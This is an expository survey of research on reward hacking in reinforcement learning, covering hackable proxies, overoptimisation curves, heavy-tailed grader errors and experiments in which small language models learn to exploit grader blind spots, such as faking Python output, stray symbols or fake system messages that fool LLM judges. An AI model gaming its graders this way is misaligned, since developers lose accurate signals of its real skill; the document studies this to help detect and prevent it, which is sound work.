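In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out how often there is a simplified reward that can never mislead, however training proceeds. They call two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If no change of policy does this, the rewards are *unhackable*, and training that raises one can never lower the other.

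One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom works better. The proxy still ignores the kitchen, but whenever it scores one plan above another, the higher-scoring plan is at least as good for the owner.

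A proxy that gives the same reward of 1 for cleaning each of the three rooms can also fail. It is unhackable if the attic is worth 1 to the owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable. It gives 2 for cleaning the attic and the bedroom and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen alone, while the owner gets 2.5 from the pair and 3 from the kitchen. Small changes in what the owner wants can therefore make a safe simplification unsafe.

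All this assumes that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose instead that it can choose at random each day, and that the proxy again rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, while another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The proxy scores the first robot higher, at 0.6 against 0.5, although it cleans an average of 0.6 rooms a day and the second cleans 1.5.

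Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy reward is hackable, meaning that a change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and a policy that acts at random can change those frequencies slightly in any direction. If two rewards use different weights, some of these changes will nearly always raise one sum and lower the other. Over the set of all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless for training. A language model also acts at random, so any useful proxy that ranks even one pair of policies wrongly is hackable. This remains true even if we consider only policies that already score close to the maximum.

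For any finite set of policies, however, there is always some unhackable reward that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true one. A developer choosing among a few saved checkpoints has a finite set of policies, but the theorem doesn't show that the developer's own benchmark is such a reward.

The paper acknowledges that its definition of hackability is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only policies it misranks are ones that training would never reach. In the paper's example, an agent solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, but earns no credit for it under a dishwashing reward. Hackability shows that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. The paper concludes that a learned reward can help to train a policy, but developers should validate the policy itself before using it.

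A nearly correct proxy can still do serious harm, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows with an example. An agent passes through a useful halfway point on its way to a valuable final goal, and after reaching the goal it has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct except that it gives a small reward for being at the halfway point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final goal gives a reward of 100 and the long wait lasts 1,000 steps, so that an agent pursuing the goal averages about 0.1 per step. If the halfway point gives a reward of just 5, an agent that stays there receives 5 on every step, but it never reaches the goal and achieves nothing its designer wanted. The racing boat in the lagoon did much the same with targets meant to mark progress around the course.

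### Why quality rises and then falls

Skalse's theorem allows for optimising a proxy to lower quality at any point, but in many experiments quality improves for a while before it declines. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this pattern with geometry. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two directions with an angle between them.

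In a constructed example, each policy is a point on a flat map. The proxy measures how far north the policy is, while quality is the distance north plus the distance east, so the directions that raise them fastest are 45 degrees apart. Training starts at the origin and moves north, because that raises the proxy fastest. After 2 units it reaches a wall, with both the proxy and quality at 2. The wall slants to the north-west, so the only way to get further north is to follow it, going 2 units west for each unit north. The wall ends after 1 more unit north, where the proxy reaches 3, its highest possible value. Quality has fallen to 1, because moving along the wall added 1 unit north but took away 2 units east.

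The wall represents a limit on what policies can do, like the five units of effort in the earlier example. In open space, following the proxy always improves quality if the angle between the proxy's direction and the quality's direction is under 90 degrees. At a boundary the policy has to turn, and its new direction may reduce quality. A real problem has many boundaries, and quality may start to fall at any of the turns. Each turn also makes the proxy rise more slowly per unit of distance, so the danger grows as training goes on.

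A better proxy makes the turn less dangerous. If distance east affected quality only a quarter as much as distance north, the angle would be about 14 degrees, and following the wall to its end would raise quality from 2 to 2.5.

To find out how often quality falls, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial worlds, including grids, branching trees and random networks of states. In each run they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to produce ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which covered 30,400 data points.

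The researchers call the effect common but not universal. The 19.3% figure depends on how they mixed their rewards, and it includes even very small declines. Organisations don't choose proxies by random blending, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot's training will go wrong. It is more useful as evidence that the effect can occur without neural networks or clever cheating, since these worlds were small enough to solve by a standard method of calculation.

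### An early-stopping rule and its cost

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. The designer sets an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. During training, the algorithm measures how much the proxy gains for each unit of distance the policy moves. It stops when that gain falls below sin θ times the gain available in open space. Beyond that point, at least one reward that could be the true one, given the limit θ, would begin to fall.

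On the map, the proxy rises by 1 per unit of distance going north and by about 0.45 per unit along the wall. With a limit of 45 degrees, sin θ is 0.71, which is above 0.45, so training stops at the wall, just before quality falls. With a limit of 14 degrees, sin θ is 0.24, which is below 0.45, so training continues, which is also right.

The rule can stop training too early when the designer is unsure of the angle. If the angle is 14 degrees but the designer knows only that it is below 45, training stops at the wall with a quality of 2, when 2.5 was available. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

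Using it for a language model would be harder still. The designer would need the model's position in a space with a dimension for every action in every situation. The researchers suggest estimating this position from samples, which would take some resources. If the designer assumes too small a maximum angle, the guarantee no longer holds. One way they suggest to estimate the angle is to have experts judge the true reward directly, but an organisation that has resorted to a convenient evaluation may not have such judgements.

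### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in language models. Asking people to judge every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the network). They generated 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer was always the one the gold model scored higher. They set aside a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised answers for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold model scored those answers.

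They optimised with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n* sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, generates *n* answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the distance from the starting model as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, the divergence depends only on *n* and equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms.

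The gold score, which stands for quality and starts at zero, followed a different curve for each method:

- best-of-*n*: quality = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: quality = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The number α sets the early rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the proxy model and its training data. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*, values invented for easy arithmetic, quality peaks at *d* = 2, where it equals 1, and returns to zero at *d* = 4.

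| Answers per question, *n* | Distance, *d* | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| about 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

With these values, going from 150 answers to 1,000 takes a lot of computing and makes the result slightly worse. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million answers per question, so few developers using this method would see it happen. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Without a penalty to restrain it, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

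With the same α and β, the reinforcement-learning curve would peak at *d* ≈ 20 and return to zero at *d* ≈ 55. This compares only the shapes of the curves, since the fitted values differ between methods, but it fits the researchers' finding that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the answers and to spoil them. They concluded that KL divergence is not a suitable measure for comparing the strength of two different methods. A policy can move a long way in directions that do not affect the grader's score, while a small, well-aimed change may alter its behaviour completely.

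The researchers proposed the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, then used it to successfully predict the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right at its starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so quality declined more slowly. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but quality peaked at almost the same distance for both. A KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping early. It did not improve quality at any given distance, though the researchers cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

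If random error were the proxy's only flaw, quality would have kept rising as long as the proxy score did. Because quality fell, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves towards answers unlike any the proxy learned from. They connect α with regressional Goodhart, a loss that applies from the start. This explanation is plausible, but another mechanism could have produced the same curves.

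These fits are now of historical interest. They come from GPT-3 models and one set of prompts, and the final judge was a reward model of the same family as the proxies. The experiment does not measure any difference between what human judges choose and what people really want, or the larger gap when an organisation's written standard misses the quality it cares about.

Later work gives the reinforcement-learning curve some support outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers. The same formula fitted these results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. So a developer can't avoid overoptimisation just by removing the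 reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

### Rare but enormous errors

When optimisation is strong, a grader's rare, very large errors can matter more than the size of its typical error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. It distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, in which pushing the metric further does nothing for the goal, from a *strong* one, in which pushing it further does harm. The strong form is more likely when the tail is long.

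In reinforcement learning, the tail also determines whether a KL penalty can keep optimisation from separating the score from the quality. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a score is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays arbitrarily close to zero.

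A policy can raise its average score while diverging little from the starting model by behaving normally nearly all the time and occasionally getting an enormous score. Suppose the starting model's scores have a heavy tail, with a 1/*t*³ chance of scoring above *t*. The new policy raises the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which adds at least 10 to the average score. The divergence is about 0.01 × log(0.01/0.000000001), or roughly 0.15 after a small correction. Aiming for rarer and larger scores achieves the same gain with even less divergence, as this constructed comparison with a lighter, exponential tail shows.

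| Score to exceed, *t* | New chance of exceeding it | Divergence if the old chance was 1/*t*³ | Divergence if the old chance was e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 10.0 |

Each policy in the table gains at least 10 points. With the heavy tail, the divergence approaches zero, so a penalty on divergence hardly discourages the policy. With the exponential tail, the divergence stays at about 10, however the policy distributes its very high scores. The quality of the heavy-tailed policy's answers barely changes on average, because more than 99% of them are the same as before and the rest get their huge scores through the grader's mistakes. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, though an enormous score with no improvement over the starting model need not be a disaster in itself.

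The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty the score and the divergence are more likely to both keep growing, so quality could also improve. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed value. The policy can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme without increasing the divergence, and it gains little by improving its ordinary answers.

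They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with both, and used the larger one to score 16,000 passages written by a chatbot. Most results looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring nonsense found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have added about 13 units of divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out more exploitable text, and newer reward models may behave differently.

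This result is reassuring about tails, but it makes the clear decline in quality in the 2022 experiments harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty lets quality rise indefinitely. The OpenAI reward models used in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Kwa and colleagues favour a different explanation, that errors and quality are not independent, so the answers the grader overrates most are also worse.

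One of their examples shows how much independence matters. Quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The grader scores answers correctly when their quality is above 1 or below −1, but makes random errors on the rest, spread twice as widely as quality itself. These errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet if a developer accepts only answers with extremely high scores, nearly all of them will be middling answers that the grader badly overrated. Those answers can't have a quality above 1, and only a few of the others accepted will be excellent. If the errors had been independent of quality and suitably light-tailed, the same selection would have found better and better answers without limit.

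A pass-or-fail score has no tail, so catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur with it, but a KL penalty may still not prevent cheating. Suppose the starting model cheats on a test in one answer out of 1,000. Making it cheat every time takes a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the divergence is multiplied by 0.001, as in R1-Zero, the penalty is about 0.007, against a reward of 1 for passing. Whether the model learns to cheat in training depends on how often it cheats to begin with and how reliably the grader accepts the cheat.

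### When a proxy stays harmless

In the most favourable case, the grader's errors are independent of quality and very large errors are sufficiently rare. More optimisation then brings more quality, and the only loss is the wasted effort seen with the 1,000 drafts. Independence is a strong assumption for a grader that has learned from examples, since it may rely on features such as length that themselves affect quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to formalise the problem without assuming independence.

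A proxy that omits some attributes can also be harmless if training doesn't change them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain in a suitably built proxy is then a real gain. If training does change them, a designer can reward whatever most needs improvement at the time. In the example with five units of effort, moving a little effort from *b* to *a* helps at first, because *a* is scarce, and stops helping when the two are equal. A proxy that rewards *a* therefore helps only early in training and does harm later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small, efficient steps of this kind improve the outcome if somebody keeps checking which attributes matter most and changes the proxy in time.

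Mathematics problems with known answers come fairly close to the favourable case because the reward differs only slightly from what the developer wants, although R1-Zero's score did not measure readability.

It is hard to tell from the score alone when these conditions fail. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to *d*, while the gold score levelled off and then fell. Following Neth's advice to stop when things get worse therefore requires a separate measure of quality, even if it is too slow or expensive to use as the reward.

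## Which of a grader's errors a model learns to exploit

A grader's *blind spot*, a kind of bad output that it systematically accepts, affects training only if the policy produces that output and the grader rewards it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that one judge, a language model with 35 billion parameters, accepted a lone punctuation mark as the correct answer to 85% of 471 mathematics problems. A policy that always writes out a solution never earns a reward from this flaw, so training does not teach the policy to exploit it.

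Testing the grader alone therefore can't show what a model will learn from it. It also matters whether the grader's errors follow a pattern, because a model can't learn to cause errors that occur at random.

### Random and systematic error

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a grader's error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it depends on what the question or the answer contains. A grader that misjudges one answer in ten by chance makes random errors. One that passes every answer containing a certain word makes systematic errors, and the model being trained can learn to use that word.

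Suppose a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, all at random. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. The difference is 0.5, down from 1 with a perfect grader, but right answers still earn more, and the policy can't change that by writing differently. This difference, one minus the two error rates, is called Youden's *J*. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an analysis which predicts that learning slows as *J* shrinks, stops when it reaches zero and reverses below that.

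Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and inverted the test results for whole groups of answers at random. With 20% of groups inverted, the model's average score on a separate set of problems stayed within one percentage point of its score with correct results, though the uncertainty was wide enough that the true loss could have been nearly three points. Inverting a group reverses all its advantages, so with 20% of groups inverted, the average policy gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its normal size.

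Random errors can still harm training. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, inverting the results of single answers seemed to do more damage than inverting whole groups, though most of these comparisons had only one or two runs. Gupta and Joshi report that one Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were inverted, but the theory predicts only slower learning.

If a grader's errors are random, a developer can correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat false positives and false negatives as random events with separate rates, and adjust the training updates to compensate. Their corrections improved reasoning whether the grader's errors were artificial or real. But according to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested this kind of correction on a false positive that the policy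 can learn to trigger.

### Rewarding one word

Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always grade correctly, and introduced faults into that program one at a time. Each training run used 256 answers per step for 500 steps, and they tested each model on 500 new sums.

| Fault in the grader | Accuracy after training, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy after training, OLMo3-7B |
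|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

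The Qwen model scored about three points lower when the grader accepted half of all wrong answers at random. It lost its ability to do the task when the grader accepted only the wrong answers that contained "python". The models learned to write something resembling Python code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic. Accepting wrong answers that contained "Certainly" did less harm because a model can put that word in front of a correct solution. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer scored 1, so better solutions could barely raise the model's reward.

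The researchers measured this difference with what they call *conditional advantage*, the average advantage a correct grader would give to answers containing a phrase. A negative value means the phrase tends to appear in worse answers. They then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, one training run for each, and found that the damage depended on conditional advantage and on how often the phrase appeared at the start.

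Two of the phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's answers. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat its instructions over and over, and accuracy fell to about 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of answers. The model stopped using it before the reward could make it common, and accuracy reached 89%. These are single runs, but they show that a grader's blind spot can stop affecting training because the model abandons the behaviour early.

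In another run, the researchers used the grader that accepted "python" to train a different Qwen model, one already trained to follow instructions. This model never wrote the word during training, and it learned as if the grader had no fault. Whether a model exploits the error also depends on how reliably the grader accepts the trigger. The original models didn't exploit "python" when it earned the false reward only half the time.

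False negatives usually did less harm, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever the grader rejected. When the grader rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but each had also learned an unwanted habit.

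### Multiplying the two rates

Lyu and colleagues calculate *exposure* by multiplying two rates. The first is the policy's *propensity*, which is how often it produces a given kind of bad answer before training changes it. The second is the grader's *false-positive rate*, which is the share of those answers that it accepts. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of rewards for such answers in each early step.

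Here is a constructed example with 256 answers per step and three kinds of empty answer.

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Rewarded answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray symbols | 4% | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| Unsupported claim of proof | 1% | 0.90 | 2.3 |
| Opening phrase with no reasoning after it | 2% | 0.60 | 3.1 |

The empty opening phrase brings the policy the most rewards, so the prediction is that the policy will exploit it first. A developer who tested only the grader would worry most about the claim of proof, and one who looked only at what the policy writes would worry most about the stray symbols.

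### Testing the prediction

To test this, Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The reward came entirely from a judge, a second language model that compared the first model's answer with the correct one. A hidden rule-based program recorded which answers were actually correct but did not affect training.

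They collected 14 patterns of empty answer, including gibberish, a single word of approval, fake system messages and claims of authority. They then tested seven judges on 471 problems, using the same example of each pattern for every problem, except for the gibberish, which used new random characters each time. xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct accepted an unsupported claim of proof on 90%.

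Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the untrained policy matched any of the patterns, so even a judge that accepted every pattern would have rewarded them fewer than 0.03 times per step. The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of those answers with the patterns. They prepared three versions of the policy this way, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. This let them vary the policy's propensity to write a pattern without changing how the judges treated it.

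They then sampled each version to measure its propensities and recorded all the exposures before training. The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each, with 32 questions per step and 8 answers per question. Of these runs, 24 used four of the judges, with 12 runs on hard questions and 12 on easy ones. Another 9 runs, all on hard questions, used the other three judges, which the researchers had held back to see whether the results carried over. The last 3 were controls without planted patterns. The researchers tested the policy every ten steps. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test answers that used it, were wrong and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two tests in a row.

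The policy exploited a blind spot in 12 of the 36 runs.

| Measure taken before training | Correct predictions of the first exploited pattern, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 |
| Propensity alone | 2 |

In 5 of the 12 runs, the first pattern the model exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity, as in the constructed example.

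Exposure has a smaller advantage when the aim is only to separate dangerous patterns from harmless ones. Across the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate and 84.7% for propensity. An audit of the judge alone would therefore have caught most of the dangerous patterns. Propensity helped most in predicting which pattern the policy would exploit first when the judge readily accepted several.

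Exposure also helped predict when exploitation would begin. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, which is expected if a pattern needs a fairly constant number of rewards to spread. In the main runs, exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time exploitation began. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step became an exploit within the 300 steps.

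The researchers' fitted formula predicts about step 89 for the empty opening phrase in the constructed example, and about step 107 for the stray symbols if they had no competition. But the formula's 90% range for a pattern predicted at step 82 runs from 44 to 153, so a difference of 18 steps is well within the error. When two exposures are this close, the pattern with the higher one is only slightly more likely to come first.

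### Fewer planted patterns, and a patched judge

The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would expect in ordinary data. The researchers therefore ran six more experiments, each with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure favoured one pattern while either propensity or the false-positive rate favoured the other. They ran each pair twice, and the table gives the figures for the first run.

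| Exploited first | Rewards per step | Other planted pattern | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority (2.1% × 0.61) | 3.3 | Claim of proof (0.6% × 0.90) | 1.4 |
| Stray symbol (2.5% × 0.69) | 4.3 | Empty opening phrase (0.7% × 0.86) | 1.5 |
| Claim of proof (1.4% × 0.90) | 3.2 | Imitation system message (1.9% × 0.30) | 1.4 |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, within the predicted range of steps. This is stronger evidence than the main runs give, because each of these six runs had its own starting policy, while the 12 main runs with exploitation shared just three. However, the researchers deliberately chose clear cases, in which one exposure was at least twice the other. They abandoned an earlier pair because their measurements were too uncertain for them to be confident that exposure and propensity favoured different patterns.

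In four further runs, the researchers imitated a developer who patches one blind spot. They repeated earlier runs but added a rule that rejected one pattern whatever the judge decided. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. When the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, the policy still exploited the same pattern first as in the earlier run. In two runs, the rule instead blocked the pattern the policy had exploited before. The policy switched to another, and blocking delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

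The failed prediction involved a fake system message that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the message was rewarded hardly more often than a typical answer and never spread. GRPO reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers to the same prompt.

All these results come from one small policy and one kind of mathematics problem, and the researchers already knew the patterns. Planting the patterns may also have made them unusually easy to measure, since all except the gibberish were fixed strings that the policy had learned to repeat. Still, low levels of contamination did matter in another experiment, which Gupta and Joshi describe. Only 1.2% of the example solutions used to prepare six models contained cheating, and two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

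### Why hard questions make exploits more likely

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the policy exploited the grader's blind spots only on hard questions. A question counted as hard if the starting model solved it in one or two of eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it in five to seven. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their questions, exploitation appeared in 7 of the runs on hard questions and none of the runs on easy ones.

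Part of the reason is how GRPO turns scores into advantages. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the answers in a group of 8, the advantage of each accepted answer is

√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)).

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the sample standard deviation, which uses one less than the group size as its divisor. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. On a hard question, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so the update makes it much more probable. On an easy question, several real solutions are rewarded too, so the exploit's advantage is smaller.

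The rejected attempts count too. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability *f*, the pattern's average advantage is roughly

(*f* − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Suppose the judge accepts a trick 60% of the time. On hard questions, where it accepts 20% of all answers, the trick has an average advantage of +1.0. On easy questions, where it accepts 65%, the trick's average advantage is about −0.1, so training slightly discourages it. This probably explains why patterns worth up to 9.4 rewards per step failed to spread on the easy questions. With this average advantage in place of the false-positive rate, the combined score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time.

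Difficulty may not be the only cause, because the hard and easy questions came partly from different collections. But the explanation doesn't depend on dividing by the standard deviation, because without that step an accepted answer would still have gained about twice as much on the hard questions.

Developers have good reasons to train on hard questions, since the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all succeed. But hard questions also make each successful exploit more valuable. If a developer moves to harder questions as the model improves, the model may therefore start exploiting a previously harmless blind spot in the grader, even though the grader hasn't changed.

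### When a second exploit takes over

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it poorly predicts what happens once the first exploit has spread. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy later adopted a second exploit, and each time the second had a higher false-positive rate than the first.

Suppose, for example, that the judge wrongly accepts the first exploit 60% of the time, and that nearly every answer now uses it. The average score in a group is then about 0.6, so the exploit no longer has an advantage on average. Another pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an average advantage of about +0.6 when the policy writes it. That pattern can therefore replace the first exploit, even though it was initially too rare to spread first.

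This happened quickly in some of the runs with two planted patterns. In one, the stray symbol became an exploit at step 40 and the empty opening phrase at step 50. In another, the policy stopped writing the pattern with the higher false-positive rate before it could benefit from it, so the first exploit remained. The false-positive rate therefore predicts the later exploit better than the first, provided the policy still produces the pattern.

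A developer who blocks one exploit should not assume that the rest of the audit still applies. Training since then will have changed how likely the model is to produce each pattern, as well as the average score against which each pattern is compared.

### Accurate graders can make poor rewards

A judge's accuracy did not predict whether the policy would exploit it, though a developer choosing a judge will probably look at accuracy first. On the policy's ordinary answers, xVerify was 98.5% accurate and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the judges held back for later tests, was 98.7% accurate. The policy never exploited xVerify, but it exploited the Qwen judge in both of the two-pattern runs that used it.

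Another pair of judges shows this more clearly, because one is the other with extra training in checking answers. That training raised accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but the share of problems on which the judge accepted a stray symbol also rose, from 13% to 63%. On hard questions, the policy exploited the original judge in one of three runs and the more accurate version in all three.

A judge's accuracy doesn't reveal these errors because people measure it on ordinary answers. At a rate of 19 in 174,760, a sample of 1,000 answers would probably contain none of the 14 patterns, so a judge could accept all 14 and still score almost perfectly. Reinforcement learning can then make these rare answers most of the policy's output, at which point the original accuracy figure no longer applies.

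A grader with a lower false-positive rate can produce a worse model. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a grader accepted wrong sums that were close to the true value. A second grader accepted only those that were too high, and a third only those that were too low, so each let through half the range of errors. Models trained on these one-sided graders did worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors, unlike symmetrical ones, steadily push the model towards guesses that are too high or too low.

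Simple programs can have the same problem when they extract the final answer from a longer text. Suppose a checker passes any solution that contains the right number anywhere. It might agree well with human markers on ordinary solutions, since a model that gets a sum wrong seldom writes the right number elsewhere by chance. But using the checker as a reward in training would encourage the model to list many numbers.

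A stricter checker might read only a number inside a designated tag. If a model solves 40% of problems and uses the tag half the time, regardless of whether it is right, it scores 20%. Teaching it to use the tag every time would double its score without improving its mathematics. With either checker, the score can rise without any improvement in the skill the developer wanted to teach, even though the first passes bad answers and this one fails good ones.

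Results with real graders also show that a grader can be accurate without being very useful as a reward. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classified answers far more accurately than a common rule-based checker, but using it as the reward raised a model's results by only 0.8 points. They also describe a reward model that withstood attacks designed to find its weaknesses, but that a policy learned to exploit during reinforcement learning.

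### Exploits that models fail to find

*Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, to make models cheat. The researchers assembled about 750 programming problems and graders with 26 kinds of exploitable fault, and put hints about the faults in the problem descriptions. They then trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless they were instructed to look for exploits.

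The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while the Qwen model used fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to cheat but differed in how readily they did so, which fits the idea that propensity limits what training can reinforce. EleutherAI offers this only as a possible explanation for the slow learning, and it did not run the same reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS.

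Ability also matters, because a model that can't produce an exploit has zero propensity for it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, gave early evidence of this from simulated tasks such as traffic control. More capable agents often earned more of a faulty reward while doing worse at the real task, and sometimes the change came abruptly once capability passed a threshold. Though now mainly of historical interest, the result is a reason not to assume that a grader that caused no trouble with a weaker model will be safe for a stronger one.

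Some grader errors regularly lead to rewards for wrong answers, yet the model does not learn to produce more of those answers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on programming problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. The models produced such programs from the start and were rewarded for them, but their share did not grow over 400 steps. The models also did not do measurably worse on new problems than models trained with much more thorough tests. The wrong programs differed from one another and looked like real attempts to solve the problems.

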